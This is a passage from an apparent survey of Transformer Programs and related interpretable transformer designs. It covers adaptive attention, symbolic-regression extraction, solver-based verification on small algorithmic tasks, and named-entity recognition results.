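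It is also unclear whether a blended head converts exactly into code. Suppose the rule selects position 2, the scores give weights of 0.2 to position 2 and 0.8 to position 5, and the gate gives the rule a weight of 0.3. The blended weights are then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 for position 2 and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for position 5. If the head reads only the position with the most weight, it reads position 5, but code that contains only the rule reads position 2. Otherwise, the head writes a mixture, which is not a value of any categorical variable. An exact program would have to include the scores and the gate.

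Lai-Dang and colleagues write in their appendix that the extraction procedure is essentially the same as in 2023, and that blending affects the code only by changing which rules the network learns. The programs printed there contain rules and calls to `select_closest`, but no scores or gates. Such code would match the network exactly only if the scores never changed the outcome after training, and they do not report comparing the network's answers with the code's.

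### Counts that depend on position

A numerical head in a Transformer Program can count matches by adding 1 for each. Lai-Dang and colleagues combine these values with a partly learned encoding of the position. Suppose the values at four positions become 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The two 1s add up to 2.5 in the input 0112 and to 2.4 in 1012. The sum still shows that there are two matches, but it also carries information about where they are. This could help when a task breaks ties by position.

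However, the sums are no longer small whole numbers. With eight positions, any subset might match, so there can be up to 256 different sums. A lookup table for two such sums could need 65,536 rows, compared with 81 for two ordinary counts. Friedman and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty with learned numerical inputs. The appendix on extraction does not explain how to convert these heads.

### Accuracy and program length

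Lai-Dang and colleagues compared the full design with their own runs of the original one:

| Task | Original: accuracy | Adaptive: accuracy | Original: lines | Adaptive: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 100% | 100% | 107 | 101 |
| Reversal | 99.74% | 99.99% | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 99.94% | 99.95% | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 66.78% | 91.81% | 586 | 513 |
| Sorting | 99.98% | 99.86% | 945 | 895 |
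| Most frequent | 76.44% | 80.80% | 1,334 | 894 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.69% | 99.93% | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Dyck-2 | 97.98% | 98.14% | 1,316 | 1,065 |

Accuracy changes by more than half a percentage point on only two tasks, double histogram and most frequent.

The gain on double histogram depends on an unusually weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues reported 98.40% on this task in 2023, which is higher than the adaptive design's 91.81%. The other baselines are within about one point of the 2023 figures, which suggests something went wrong with this one. Results on this task vary widely between random seeds, so it may just have been a poor run. Lai-Dang and colleagues also trained on fewer examples (10,000) than Friedman and colleagues did.

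The line counts are also unusual. Lai-Dang and colleagues count each branch and return statement in a matching rule, each call that selects positions or combines values, and the steps that compute the final scores. Their list does not mention the lookup tables, which can have dozens of entries each. The counts are therefore not comparable with those of Friedman and colleagues, whose shortened program for the most frequent task had 666 lines, including library functions.

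Some of the reduction comes from simpler rules. In the original program for double histogram, one head has seven branches for its eight query positions. The corresponding head in the adaptive program has four, because three positions match position 7 and another three match position 6. The shorter rule does not explain why those positions help solve the task.

To find out which changes mattered, Lai-Dang and colleagues trained models with every combination of them on the most frequent task:

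| Changes included | Accuracy | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44% | 1,334 |
| Sparsemax transition | 73.61% | 920 |
| Blended attention | 77.34% | 896 |
| Position-aware counts | 76.26% | 1,028 |
| Sparsemax and blended attention | 78.25% | 850 |
| Sparsemax and position-aware counts | 75.01% | 939 |
| Blended attention and position-aware counts | 78.62% | 938 |
| All three | 80.80% | 894 |

Averaged over these combinations, blended attention adds 3.4 points and position-aware counts add 1.3, while the sparsemax transition makes almost no difference. Blended attention, the most useful change, also casts the most doubt on exact conversion. The table gives only one accuracy per combination, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

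The paper also tests heads that use only the score. They did worse than the full design on the most frequent (74.15%) and double histogram (79.68%) tasks, but slightly better on Dyck-2 (98.49%). The column for blended attention repeats the results of the full design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blending.

### A reimplementation with worse results

Lee and colleagues built their own version of the adaptive design and tested it on the "most frequent" task, which they call frequency ranking. Over five seeds it averaged 64.98% token accuracy, compared with 81.78% for the original design. The best adaptive seed reached 68.91%, far below the original design's worst seed at 80.90%.

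The reimplementation differed from the original in several ways. Lee and colleagues used four layers with 16 heads and two feed-forward layers each, while Lai-Dang and colleagues searched over networks with two or three layers and four or eight heads. The reimplementation also changed how the network encodes its categorical and numerical inputs. Lee and colleagues averaged over seeds, whereas Lai-Dang and colleagues reported the best setting from their search. The task size may also have differed, because the 2025 paper gives a maximum length of 8 in the main text and 16 in an appendix.

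None of this explains why the adaptive version did so much worse than the original design under the same conditions. The extra parts may need careful tuning, or the reimplementation may differ in an important detail. Either way, the advantage reported in 2025 does not carry over reliably to a different network and codebase.

### Symbolic regression

The Discrete Transformer removes categorical variables altogether. A real-valued variable has too many possible values to list in a complete table, so the paper instead uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs.

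They ran the search with PySR, an open-source program for scientific research that Cranmer introduced in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). PySR keeps several populations of candidate formulas. It changes parts of them at random, combines pieces of different formulas, simplifies the results and adjusts the constants. It also records the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) defines complexity as the number of nodes in the formula's tree, where every variable, constant and operation is a node.

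Suppose the data come from a function that returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The constant 0.5 has one node and is off by 0.5 in every case. The formulas $(x-y)\times(x-y)$, with seven nodes, and $x+y-2xy$, with nine, are both always right. A search that balances accuracy against complexity would select the seven-node formula. But the two formulas can differ on numbers other than bits. For $x=2$ and $y=0$, the shorter one gives 4 and the longer one gives 2. If a network can also receive other numbers, we can't tell from its answers on bits which formula describes it.

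Symbolic regression works best on small, separate functions. With 1,000 candidate formulas for each of two functions, fitting them separately means considering 2,000 formulas, while fitting their combination means considering a million. Tan and colleagues also tried replacing the feed-forward layers of ordinary language models with formulas. Because these layers work on long vectors, the team first had to compress the vectors. At most settings, the compression alone accounted for nearly all the loss in prediction quality.

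A formula may work better than the network it came from. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one simulated path of a chaotic system and fitted formulas to part of the network. On 200 new paths, predictions made with the formulas had much smaller average errors than the network's predictions. This is useful for a scientist studying the system, but the formulas would give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know how the network would behave on those paths.

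An earlier method, MIPS, applied symbolic regression to recurrent networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained the smallest network they could find for each task and looked for clusters in its memory vectors. A network that adds two binary numbers had four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Other networks stored whole numbers after scaling and shifting them. For example, multiplying 1, 2, 4 and 5 by 1.5 and adding 0.2 gives 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. MIPS recovers the whole numbers, lists how the network updates them, and searches for a formula that reproduces the list. It produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks.

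### How the Discrete Transformer works

Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from that benchmark but used a transformer. Each variable in its residual stream is a single real number. As in a Transformer Program, every module reads selected variables and appends its output as a new variable. Attention only moves numbers between positions, and the feed-forward parts only calculate with numbers at the same position.

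An attention head reads one variable as its query and another as its key. It turns each number into a vector, because if it multiplied the two numbers directly, a positive query would always give the highest score to the largest key. To make these vectors, the head divides the range of possible numbers into intervals, learns a vector for each boundary, and interpolates between the two nearest ones. The score is the dot product of the query and key vectors plus a learned bonus that depends on the distance between the positions. During training, the softmax–sparsemax blend of Lai-Dang and colleagues turns these scores into weights, while the temperature falls from 10.0 to 0.1. By the end, the head copies the number at one position unchanged.

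Each layer also has several small feed-forward networks, which usually read two numbers and write one. The final answer is a weighted sum of all the variables.

Limiting these networks to two inputs keeps the search for formulas manageable, but can make training harder. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-layer model on the parity of the last three bits. The model could have computed this by combining two bits in the first layer and adding the third in the second, but it didn't learn to. With three inputs per network, it succeeded. Allowing four inputs made the results worse on two tasks for which two were enough.

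### Recovering a program

Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head attends to the position a fixed distance back or to the largest or smallest recent value, and they use PySR to fit formulas to the feed-forward networks. To assemble the program, they start from the final weighted sum, drop variables with very small weights, and keep replacing the remaining variables with their definitions until only the inputs are left.

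In one task, the model must output the larger of the current number and the previous one. With clearer names, the recovered program is:

```
previous = value one position back
mixed    = -2.21 * (relu(current - previous) - 0.12 * current)
           - 0.26 * previous / 1.02
output   = 0.88 * previous - 0.45 * mixed + 0.12 * current
```

The function `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero. If the previous number is 3 and the current one is 5, `mixed` is −3.86 and the output is 4.98, which rounds to 5. The small error comes partly from rounding the coefficients for print. Multiplying everything out and ignoring tiny terms gives

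$$\max(x_t,x_{t-1})=x_{t-1}+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

The program starts with the previous number and adds the difference if the current number is larger.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, the model learned a different solution, in which attention heads find the larger number and copy it. In a task that simulates a spring, the model normally computes $y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t$. When the researchers prevented it from reading the two most recent outputs, it learned $y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$, which follows from applying the original rule twice. A designer can thus influence which of several equivalent programs the model learns.

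Some recovered programs depend on the format of the training data. In the running-sum task, the model reads ten numbers and then produces their running sums one at a time. The code adds the latest sum to the value nine positions back, which is the next number to include. With 12 input numbers, the next number would be 11 positions back, so this code would add the wrong one.

### Results and uncertain steps

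Zhang and colleagues tested 29 tasks on sequences of ten items, mostly with one- or two-layer models. They left out tasks whose rules PySR's basic operators could not express, such as recognizing palindromes. Of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the recovered programs solved 20 perfectly after rounding. The exceptions were binary addition (99%), balanced parentheses (98%), binary division by 3 (67%) and a simulation of magnetic motion (2%). MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24, including binary addition. The other five tasks, such as computing a moving average, involve continuous values that MIPS cannot handle. The typical error on these five ranged from less than a millionth to about 0.009.

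Zhang and colleagues present these errors as measuring how faithful the extraction is, but the errors appear to measure the program's distance from the correct answer, not from the network's answer. For division by 3, the network's mean squared error in training was 0.220. The square root of that is 0.469, exactly the error listed for the program. This suggests that the failure came from training and that extraction added little error. The match does not show that the program and the network make the same mistakes on the same inputs.

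Several steps of the recovery rely on inference. A head passes a test if it follows the pattern in a large enough share of cases, and the code then applies the pattern in every case. The two patterns also do not cover everything a head can do. Zhang and colleagues had to add a third hypothesis for one extra task, looking up a value by its key, and they allowed heads to average for another.

Some heads match neither pattern. In the tasks they tested, Zhang and colleagues found that these heads had no real effect on the answers, in some cases because no later module used their output. In other tasks, a head that does affect the answers could follow a pattern nobody has thought to test. The formulas are based on the inputs in a validation set, so they may be wrong for numbers outside its range.

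Dropping variables with small weights could also change an answer. Zhang and colleagues compared programs with and without this step on three tasks and found no loss of accuracy. The step shortened two of the programs, one from 34 to 28 lines and the other from 33 to 22. In larger models, adding a penalty on the output weights during training shortened the code much more, for example from 96 to 34 lines on the spring task.

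## Which algorithms are learned, and how correctness was checked

An exactly converted program gives the same answers as the hard model, but those answers can still be wrong. Researchers have judged the programs by three standards. Token accuracy is the share of output positions that are right. Sequence accuracy is the share of examples in which every scored position is right. Full correctness means that the program is right on every input in a stated domain. Transformer Programs reach high token accuracy on most small algorithmic tasks, but only a few are known to be fully correct, and only on inputs of at most seven symbols.

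### Three standards of success

Suppose a sorting program is tested on two lists. It sorts a list of two numbers correctly but gets one number wrong in a list of six. Seven of the eight positions are right, so token accuracy is 87.5%. Only one of the two lists is entirely right, so sequence accuracy is 50%. Unlike sequence accuracy, token accuracy gives longer answers more weight.

Long answers also give a program more chances to make a mistake. If each position had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a three-symbol answer would be entirely right 73% of the time and an eight-symbol answer 43%. In practice, errors often cluster in the same examples, which narrows the gap.

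Full correctness needs a specification $f$, which gives the right answer for each input, and a domain $D$, such as all lists of one to six numbers from 0 to 4. A program $P$ is correct on that domain if

$$P(w)=f(w)\quad\text{for every } w\in D.$$

A program can get a perfect score on a test sample and still fail on other inputs. One program discussed below fails on 42 of its 335,922 possible inputs, and a random sample of 2,000 inputs would have about a 78% chance of including none of those 42.

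### The seven RASP tasks

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven tasks from the paper that introduced RASP. Sequences had at most 16 tokens in the two bracket tasks and at most eight in the others. For each task, the table shows the best model's token accuracy, the result when they removed all numerical variables, and the sizes of the model and of the RASP program Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand. Head counts are per layer.

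| Task | Example | Token accuracy | Without numerical variables | Learned model | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | abbc → cbba | 99.79% | 99.75% | 3 layers, 8 heads | 2 layers, 1 head |
| Histogram | abbc → 1221 | 100% | 83.20% | 1 layer, 4 heads | 1 layer, 1 head |
| Double histogram | abbc → 2112 | 98.40% | 55.89% | 3 layers, 4 heads | 2 layers, 2 heads |
| Sorting | cbab → abbc | 99.83% | 99.99% | 3 layers, 8 heads | 2 layers, 1 head |
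| Most frequent | abbc → bac | 75.69% | 64.13% | 3 layers, 8 heads | 3 layers, 2 heads |
| Dyck-1 | `()())` → PTPTF | 99.30% | 99.43% | 3 layers, 8 heads | 2 layers, 1 head |
| Dyck-2 | `({})(}` → PPPTPF | 99.09% | 99.17% | 3 layers, 4 heads | 3 layers, 1 head |

The models scored above 99% on five of the seven tasks. Removing the numerical variables lowered scores on the three tasks that depend on counting, but made no real difference on the bracket tasks. This is surprising, because the natural way to check brackets is to count how many are still open. The models must have found another way, perhaps combining many local patterns like the circuit for mismatched neighbors described earlier.

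The learned models are mostly larger than the hand-written ones, but the comparison is not entirely fair. RASP solutions for sorting use a "less than" comparison, which Transformer Programs lack, and the one for Dyck-2 needs score-based attention. The 2023 search also tried only four or eight heads per layer, so it could not have found a solution with one head per layer. Reversal is the fairest comparison, because its hand-written two-layer, one-head solution also fits a Transformer Program's restrictions. Training still produced its best result with three layers of eight heads, and the training loss does not reward shorter programs.

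One example is a sorting model with two layers of four heads, which is more than 99% accurate and converts to about 300 lines of Python. One head checks whether the input contains a 1 if the output position is 1 or 2, and a 4 if the output position is between 3 and 6. If the number is present, the classifier becomes more likely to output it at that position. Small numbers do tend to belong near the front, but this rule does not determine the right place for any number. Two other heads together copy a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. The classifier adds up many such hints, and the totals usually favor the right answer. Across the tasks, Friedman and colleagues found "both brittle heuristics and sensible strategies".

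### Repeating the 2023 experiments

Two groups of students repeated these experiments. In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues searched a wider range of sizes, from one to four layers with up to 16 heads and eight feed-forward layers in each. They reached 100% token accuracy on histogram and sorting with a single layer each, so a good score on sorting does not require the published model's three layers. They also noticed that the published histogram model has one layer, although the 2023 paper describes a search over only two and three layers.

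In *Reproduction Blog*, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues used the published sizes. Their results for reversal, histogram and sorting were close to the originals, and they did better on the "most frequent" task, with 82.07%. But they got only 64.11% on double histogram, compared with the original 2023 result of 98.40%. When they varied the amount of data from 5,000 to 100,000 examples, the double histogram result stayed between 63% and 68%. They suspected that the original researchers had adjusted some settings without reporting it.

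Lai-Dang and colleagues got 66.78% when they ran the original design as a baseline for their adaptive version. Because two independent results are this close, their baseline now looks ordinary and the 98.40% unusually good. Friedman and colleagues kept the best of five random starts for each model size, so a single lucky start would be enough to produce the higher score.

### Complete answers in the 2026 evaluation

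Lee and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation, which also measured sequence accuracy. They used the seven RASP tasks and two addition tasks from Oosterlaar and colleagues. They called the RASP task "most frequent" "frequency ranking". In plain addition, the program adds two numbers of one or two digits. Addition with hints puts a letter before each digit to show its position from the left, so 9 + 99 becomes a9+a9b9 and the answer is a1b0c8. In this example, the letter a marks the units of 9 but the tens of 99.

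For each task they tried 48 combinations of layers, heads and feed-forward layers, with five random seeds for each combination. This came to 2,160 training runs. The best models scored as follows:

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
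| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |

The best addition model gets three quarters of its tokens right but fewer than 3% of its sums, partly because token accuracy includes filler. The output has to be as long as the input, so a special filler token occupies any unused positions. For 12 + 34, the correct output is 4, 6 and three filler tokens. A program that got both digits wrong but the filler right would still have a token accuracy of 60%. Frequency ranking also needs filler, because the answer lists each symbol only once and is usually shorter than the input.

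These are the best models, and other seeds often did much worse. Sequence accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% on double histogram, from 24.0% to 39.7% on addition with hints, and from 6.7% to 19.1% on frequency ranking. On plain addition, three of the five seeds did not get a single test example entirely right. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues selected the model by token accuracy, so they chose one with a sequence accuracy of 16.45% even though another seed reached 19.1%.

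Larger models did not solve the bracket tasks. Lee and colleagues trained six-layer networks, and the best of five seeds reached 97.55% on Dyck-1, slightly below the best smaller model. On Dyck-2 the best score rose to 96.50%, but the other four seeds scored between 81.90% and 91.70%.

More data did not help with frequency ranking either. When Lee and colleagues requested 50,000 randomly sampled examples instead of 20,000, average token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 69.16%, and every seed did worse than the worst seed trained on the smaller set. They do not explain the drop. They had more success changing which examples the models trained on, choosing some by looking for inputs on which the programs failed.

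### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

Lee and colleagues searched for such failures with Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions. Given conditions on some unknown values, Z3 tries either to find values that satisfy all of them or to prove that none exist. An existing tool, Transformer Program Verification, translates the hard model into conditions that Z3 can handle.

For the histogram task with seven symbols, the unknowns are the symbols $t_1,\ldots,t_7$, each of which must come from the allowed vocabulary. A head that counts matching symbols becomes the condition

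$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{7}[t_j=t_i],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two symbols are the same and 0 otherwise. Further conditions describe the other heads, the lookup tables and the classifier's totals, which together determine the output $y_i$ at every position. The last condition requires a mistake, so at least one $y_i$ must differ from the true count. Any solution to the whole list is an input on which the model fails.

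The translation could contain errors of its own, so Lee and colleagues check each solution by running the extracted Python program on it. They accept it as a counterexample only if the program's answer is wrong. If the answer is right, they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If the search reaches this limit or runs out of time, it remains unknown whether a counterexample exists.

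Running the Python code protects against false alarms but not against missed errors. If Z3 proves that no solution exists, there is no input to run, so the result depends on a faithful translation and a complete specification. The conditions for frequency ranking, for example, require the program to list every distinct symbol in order of decreasing frequency, but they don't check the order of tied symbols, so a program could break the tie rule and still pass.

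### The histogram repair

The best histogram program had a perfect score on its test sample, but Z3 found an allowed input on which the program fails. The input is the sequence of seven 4s described earlier, which fails because the classifier has no label for 7, since no training example contained seven identical symbols.

Such inputs are extremely rare. The task uses six symbols and inputs of one to seven symbols, which gives

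$$6+6^2+\cdots+6^7=335{,}922$$

possible inputs. Only six of them contain seven identical symbols. If one drew 16,000 different training examples evenly from this domain, there would be about a 75% chance of getting none of the six.

To find out how common the errors were, Lee and colleagues tested another model of the same size, trained from a different seed, on every possible input. It failed on 42: all six inputs with seven identical symbols, and 36 of the 216 inputs in which the most common symbol occurs exactly six times. The missing label cannot explain those 36 errors, because the classifier had a label for 6. A training set drawn evenly would contain only about ten such inputs, which may not be enough to learn the classifier's weights reliably.

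Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that 45% of the examples had large counts. In 60% of these, all the symbols were the same, and in the rest, one symbol filled at least half the positions. This gave the classifier a label for 7 and many more examples with a count of 6. They retrained the whole model from five seeds, and all five models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

This is the strongest result so far for a trained Transformer Program. The check covers the whole domain, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of test sample. Lee and colleagues ran the check on the hard models, but because conversion is exact, the result also applies to the extracted programs. It held for every seed they tried. However, histogram is a simple task, which a program they wrote by hand solves with one numerical head and a lookup table.

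### The sorting repair

Lee and colleagues tried the same approach on sorting, with much less success. The inputs are lists of one to six numbers, each with five possible values, which makes 19,530 possible lists. The best program also had a perfect test score, but when given six 3s, it returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. An ordinary sorting routine cannot make this mistake, because it only rearranges the numbers in its input. A Transformer Program computes each output position separately, so its answer can include numbers that were not in the input.

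Five models trained on ordinary random data each failed on between four and 20 of the 19,530 inputs in the domain. All were more than 99.8% accurate, but none was fully correct. Lee and colleagues then tried six ways of changing the training data, with five seeds for each. The table shows how many inputs each model got wrong.

| Training data | Errors for the five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples only | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
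| 45% with one number repeated many times | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 15% with one number repeated many times | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% with one number repeated many times | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 30% resembling the remaining failures | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| 30% difficult examples, other examples kept distinct | 68, 1, 4, **0**, 2 | 15.0 |
| 50% difficult examples, other examples kept distinct | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

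The recipe with 45% repeated numbers fixed the failures that had prompted it. All five models sorted six identical numbers correctly, but they made over four times as many errors overall. Lee and colleagues' analysis suggests that repeated difficult examples had replaced others, so the models saw fewer distinct inputs. They therefore removed duplicates from the ordinary examples before adding difficult ones. One model trained this way made no errors, but the models still averaged more errors than those trained on random data alone.

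One run out of 30 succeeded, and a complete check showed that its model sorts every list in the domain. Picking the best of many runs would make a test score misleading, but it does not weaken a complete check. The result is weak evidence for the training method, however. When Lee and colleagues raised the share of difficult examples to 50%, the same seed produced a model with 14 errors.

### Addition, ranking and the other tasks

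Changes to the training data produced the largest gains on addition. Lee and colleagues set the mix of operand lengths so that 55% of the sums had two two-digit numbers, 25% had two one-digit numbers and the rest had one of each. They also requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000. Sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48% without hints and from 39.66% to 65.20% with them. Adding more heads and changing the length of training raised the best results to 76.30% and 84.22%, respectively. Because several things changed at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of the new mix of lengths.

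The best models for all nine tasks, including those that did not improve, fared as follows:

| Task | Sequence accuracy | Result of the search for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | none on any input of up to seven symbols |
| Sorting | 100.00% | none on any list of up to six numbers |
| Double histogram | 100.00% | none on any input of up to seven symbols |
| Reversal | 99.79% | turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 |
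| Dyck-1 | 98.60% | wrong on some strings of 15 brackets |
| Dyck-2 | 96.50% | wrong on some strings of 15 brackets |
| Addition with hints | 84.22% | gives 107 for 9 + 99 |
| Addition | 76.30% | gives 31 for 19 + 22 |
| Frequency ranking | 57.60% | wrong on an input of only two symbols |

Some mistakes suggest what the program failed to learn. The answer 31 for 19 + 22 is consistent with failing to carry the 1. The reversal error is odd because 3, 1, 3 reads the same in both directions, so copying the input would have worked. One Dyck-2 program correctly marked a string as invalid after a mismatched bracket, but at the next position it changed its answer to "could still become balanced", which is impossible after a mismatch.

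The figure for frequency ranking overstates the extracted program's performance, because it is the score of a soft model. It is also not directly comparable with the earlier 16.45%, because Lee and colleagues had increased the number of ties in both the training and test data. The model that failed on a two-symbol input was trained only on inputs of three or more symbols, but it also fails on inputs of lengths it was trained on.

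For double histogram, the perfect score belongs to only one of the five seeds listed in the section on training.

### What checking costs

Solver searches quickly become slow as inputs get longer. For the double histogram program, Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out errors on inputs of six symbols plus the start token. With one more symbol, it had not finished after eight hours.

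Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of seven symbols and found no errors. Trying every input succeeded where the solver had not, but the number of inputs grows sixfold with each extra symbol. They did not check the roughly 1.7 million inputs of eight symbols, although the model had also trained on inputs of that length. Dyck-2 has over a billion strings of 15 brackets, so trying them all would take far longer. A solver can find a counterexample without going through inputs one at a time, and it found errors in both bracket tasks at the full length.

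Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, also points out that checking a finite list of inputs does not require a solver. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters to choose the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches an opening one. Each task has 128 possible inputs, so running them all is enough to confirm the answers. The solver was useful for checking whether an answer stays the same when every number in the final internal vector changes by up to 0.01, because there are infinitely many such changes.

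A short calculation can show whether small changes to a classifier's inputs could change its answer. Suppose each input can change by at most 0.01, and the weights are (2, −1) for the right answer and (0.5, 1) for the competing answer. The weights differ by 1.5 and 2, so the right answer's lead can shrink by at most 0.01 × (1.5 + 2) = 0.035. If the lead is larger than that, the answer cannot change. In a Transformer Program, by contrast, every internal variable is a category or a whole number, so there are no values in between to check.

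Somani applied the same kind of check to part of a model the size of GPT-2, on 1,280 prompts about closing quotation marks. All the checks took 67 seconds in total. However, Somani first had to replace attention heads with short programs and adjust the weights attached to them, so the result does not apply to the original model.

### Proofs for inputs of any length

All of these checks stop at a fixed length or a fixed list of prompts. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* describes the first automatic method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a dialect of RASP based on counting, and it can prove statements about inputs of every length. A C-RASP program consists of rules that produce either a number or a true-or-false value at each position. Its basic operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. With clearer names, a program for Dyck-1 is:

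```
opens      = number of ( so far
closes     = number of ) so far
violation  = opens < closes
violations = number of positions with a violation so far
balanced   = (violations = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

The program accepts a string if `balanced` is true at the end. The string `())(` shows why it has to keep track of past violations:

| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
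| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `violations` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `balanced` | false | true | false | false |

The full string has two opening and two closing brackets, but it is still invalid because the second closing bracket has nothing to close.

The method translates the rules into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes a running total, equal to its previous value plus 1 or 0. To compare two programs, the method gives both the same input and uses a checker called Kind 2 to determine whether their outputs ever differ at the end of a string. Since each total depends only on the one before it, Kind 2 can work from one step to the next, as in a proof by induction, instead of proving each string length separately. If the outputs differ, Kind 2 returns a string for which they do.

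The researchers used Kind 2 to shorten programs. A trial-and-error search proposes a small program that fits some examples, and Kind 2 compares it with a longer reference program. Any input on which the two disagree becomes a new example for the search. This produced a small program with a proof of equivalence for 15 of 18 formal languages within the 300-second time limit. On Dyck-1, the search alone reached 99.5% accuracy on test examples. With Kind 2 checking its proposals, the search took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds to find a program equivalent to the reference on strings of any length.

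The method cannot settle every case, because no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one string. It also requires someone to write a correct reference program. The programs come from a direct search rather than from a trained transformer, and the researchers know of no way to restrict a transformer so that training would yield a C-RASP program. The method does not carry over directly to Transformer Programs, because they store each position as one of $k$ categories and cannot represent a position beyond the last one.

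## Named entities and text classification

The tasks in the last section involve only a few symbols, whereas English has many thousands of words. Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs to find names in news articles and to classify short texts. The programs did about as well as small standard transformers. But specialized tools for finding names do far better, and a method that ignores word order scores within 1.2 points of the programs on three of the four classification datasets.

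### Fitting English into a small program

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and deciding what kind of thing each one refers to. A common test, CoNLL-2003, uses Reuters news articles and four types of name: person, organization, location and miscellaneous. In an example from *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Ekeus is a person, U.N. is an organization and Baghdad is a location. The model must label every word. B-LOC marks the first word of a location, I-LOC marks any further words in it, and O marks words outside any name, so the labels for "in New York" are O, B-LOC, I-LOC.

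Friedman and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common words, replaced all others with a single "unknown" token, and replaced each run of digits with #, so 19.99 became #.#. The best version encoded each word as four variables with 32 possible values each. Training started from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as 300 numbers computed from a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so the model did not have to learn from the 14,041 training sentences that France and Spain are alike.

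Positions also have to fit into 32 values, which leaves room for 30 words plus a start token and an end token. Statistics in *Diffusion-MF* (Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh, 2026) show the effects of these limits. The training sentences contain 23,623 different words and numbers, so thousands of rarer words became "unknown". At least 5% of the test sentences are too long for the program.

The best model had two layers, each with eight categorical heads and one lookup table. It used no numerical variables.

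### Named-entity results

A tagger gets credit for a name only if it finds exactly the right words and the right type. Precision $P$ is the share of the names it marks that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the true names that it finds. The usual score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a text contains ten names and a tagger marks eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 66.7%.

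The table shows the 2023 results and those of Lai-Dang and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2025 and added their adaptive design. The per-word baseline gives each word its most common label in the training data.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-word baseline, 2023 | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer, 2023 | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| **Transformer Program, 2023** | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
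| Standard transformer, 2025 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| **Transformer Program, 2025** | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive Transformer Program, 2025 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

The program's lead over the baseline comes entirely from recall. It finds many more names, but those it marks are slightly less likely to be right. The two Transformer Program scores are very close, unlike those for double histogram, so this result seems easier to reproduce.

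The adaptive design did not improve F1, but it shortened the program from 991 lines to 916. These counts exclude much of what a reader would need, including the list of word codes, which has 40,000 entries for four variables and 10,000 words.

Lai-Dang and colleagues also report that the original program labeled 94.2% of words correctly. But a tagger that never found a name would score roughly 83%, because 83.3% of the words in the training data are outside any name.

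### How the program distinguishes places from organizations

Friedman and colleagues looked for the features whose classifier weights differ most between the labels B-LOC and B-ORG, and traced them back through the program. Many of the strongest features describe the word itself. Others come from the word's position or from attention heads that gather information about neighboring words.

One of these heads, in the first layer, matches each position with the one before it, as heads in the in-context learning and bracket programs do. It copies only one of the previous word's four variables, `Var3`. In the phrase "at Leeds", the word "at" has the value 3 for `Var3`, so the head writes a 3 at the position of "Leeds". The classifier has a positive weight for B-LOC when this head writes a 3, which makes it more likely to label "Leeds" as a location.

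This is sensible, but it is only one contribution to a total. "At" can also come before an organization, as in "an economist at Barclays", and then other features have to outweigh it. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading such a program as a collection of individually interpretable features rather than as a single algorithm.

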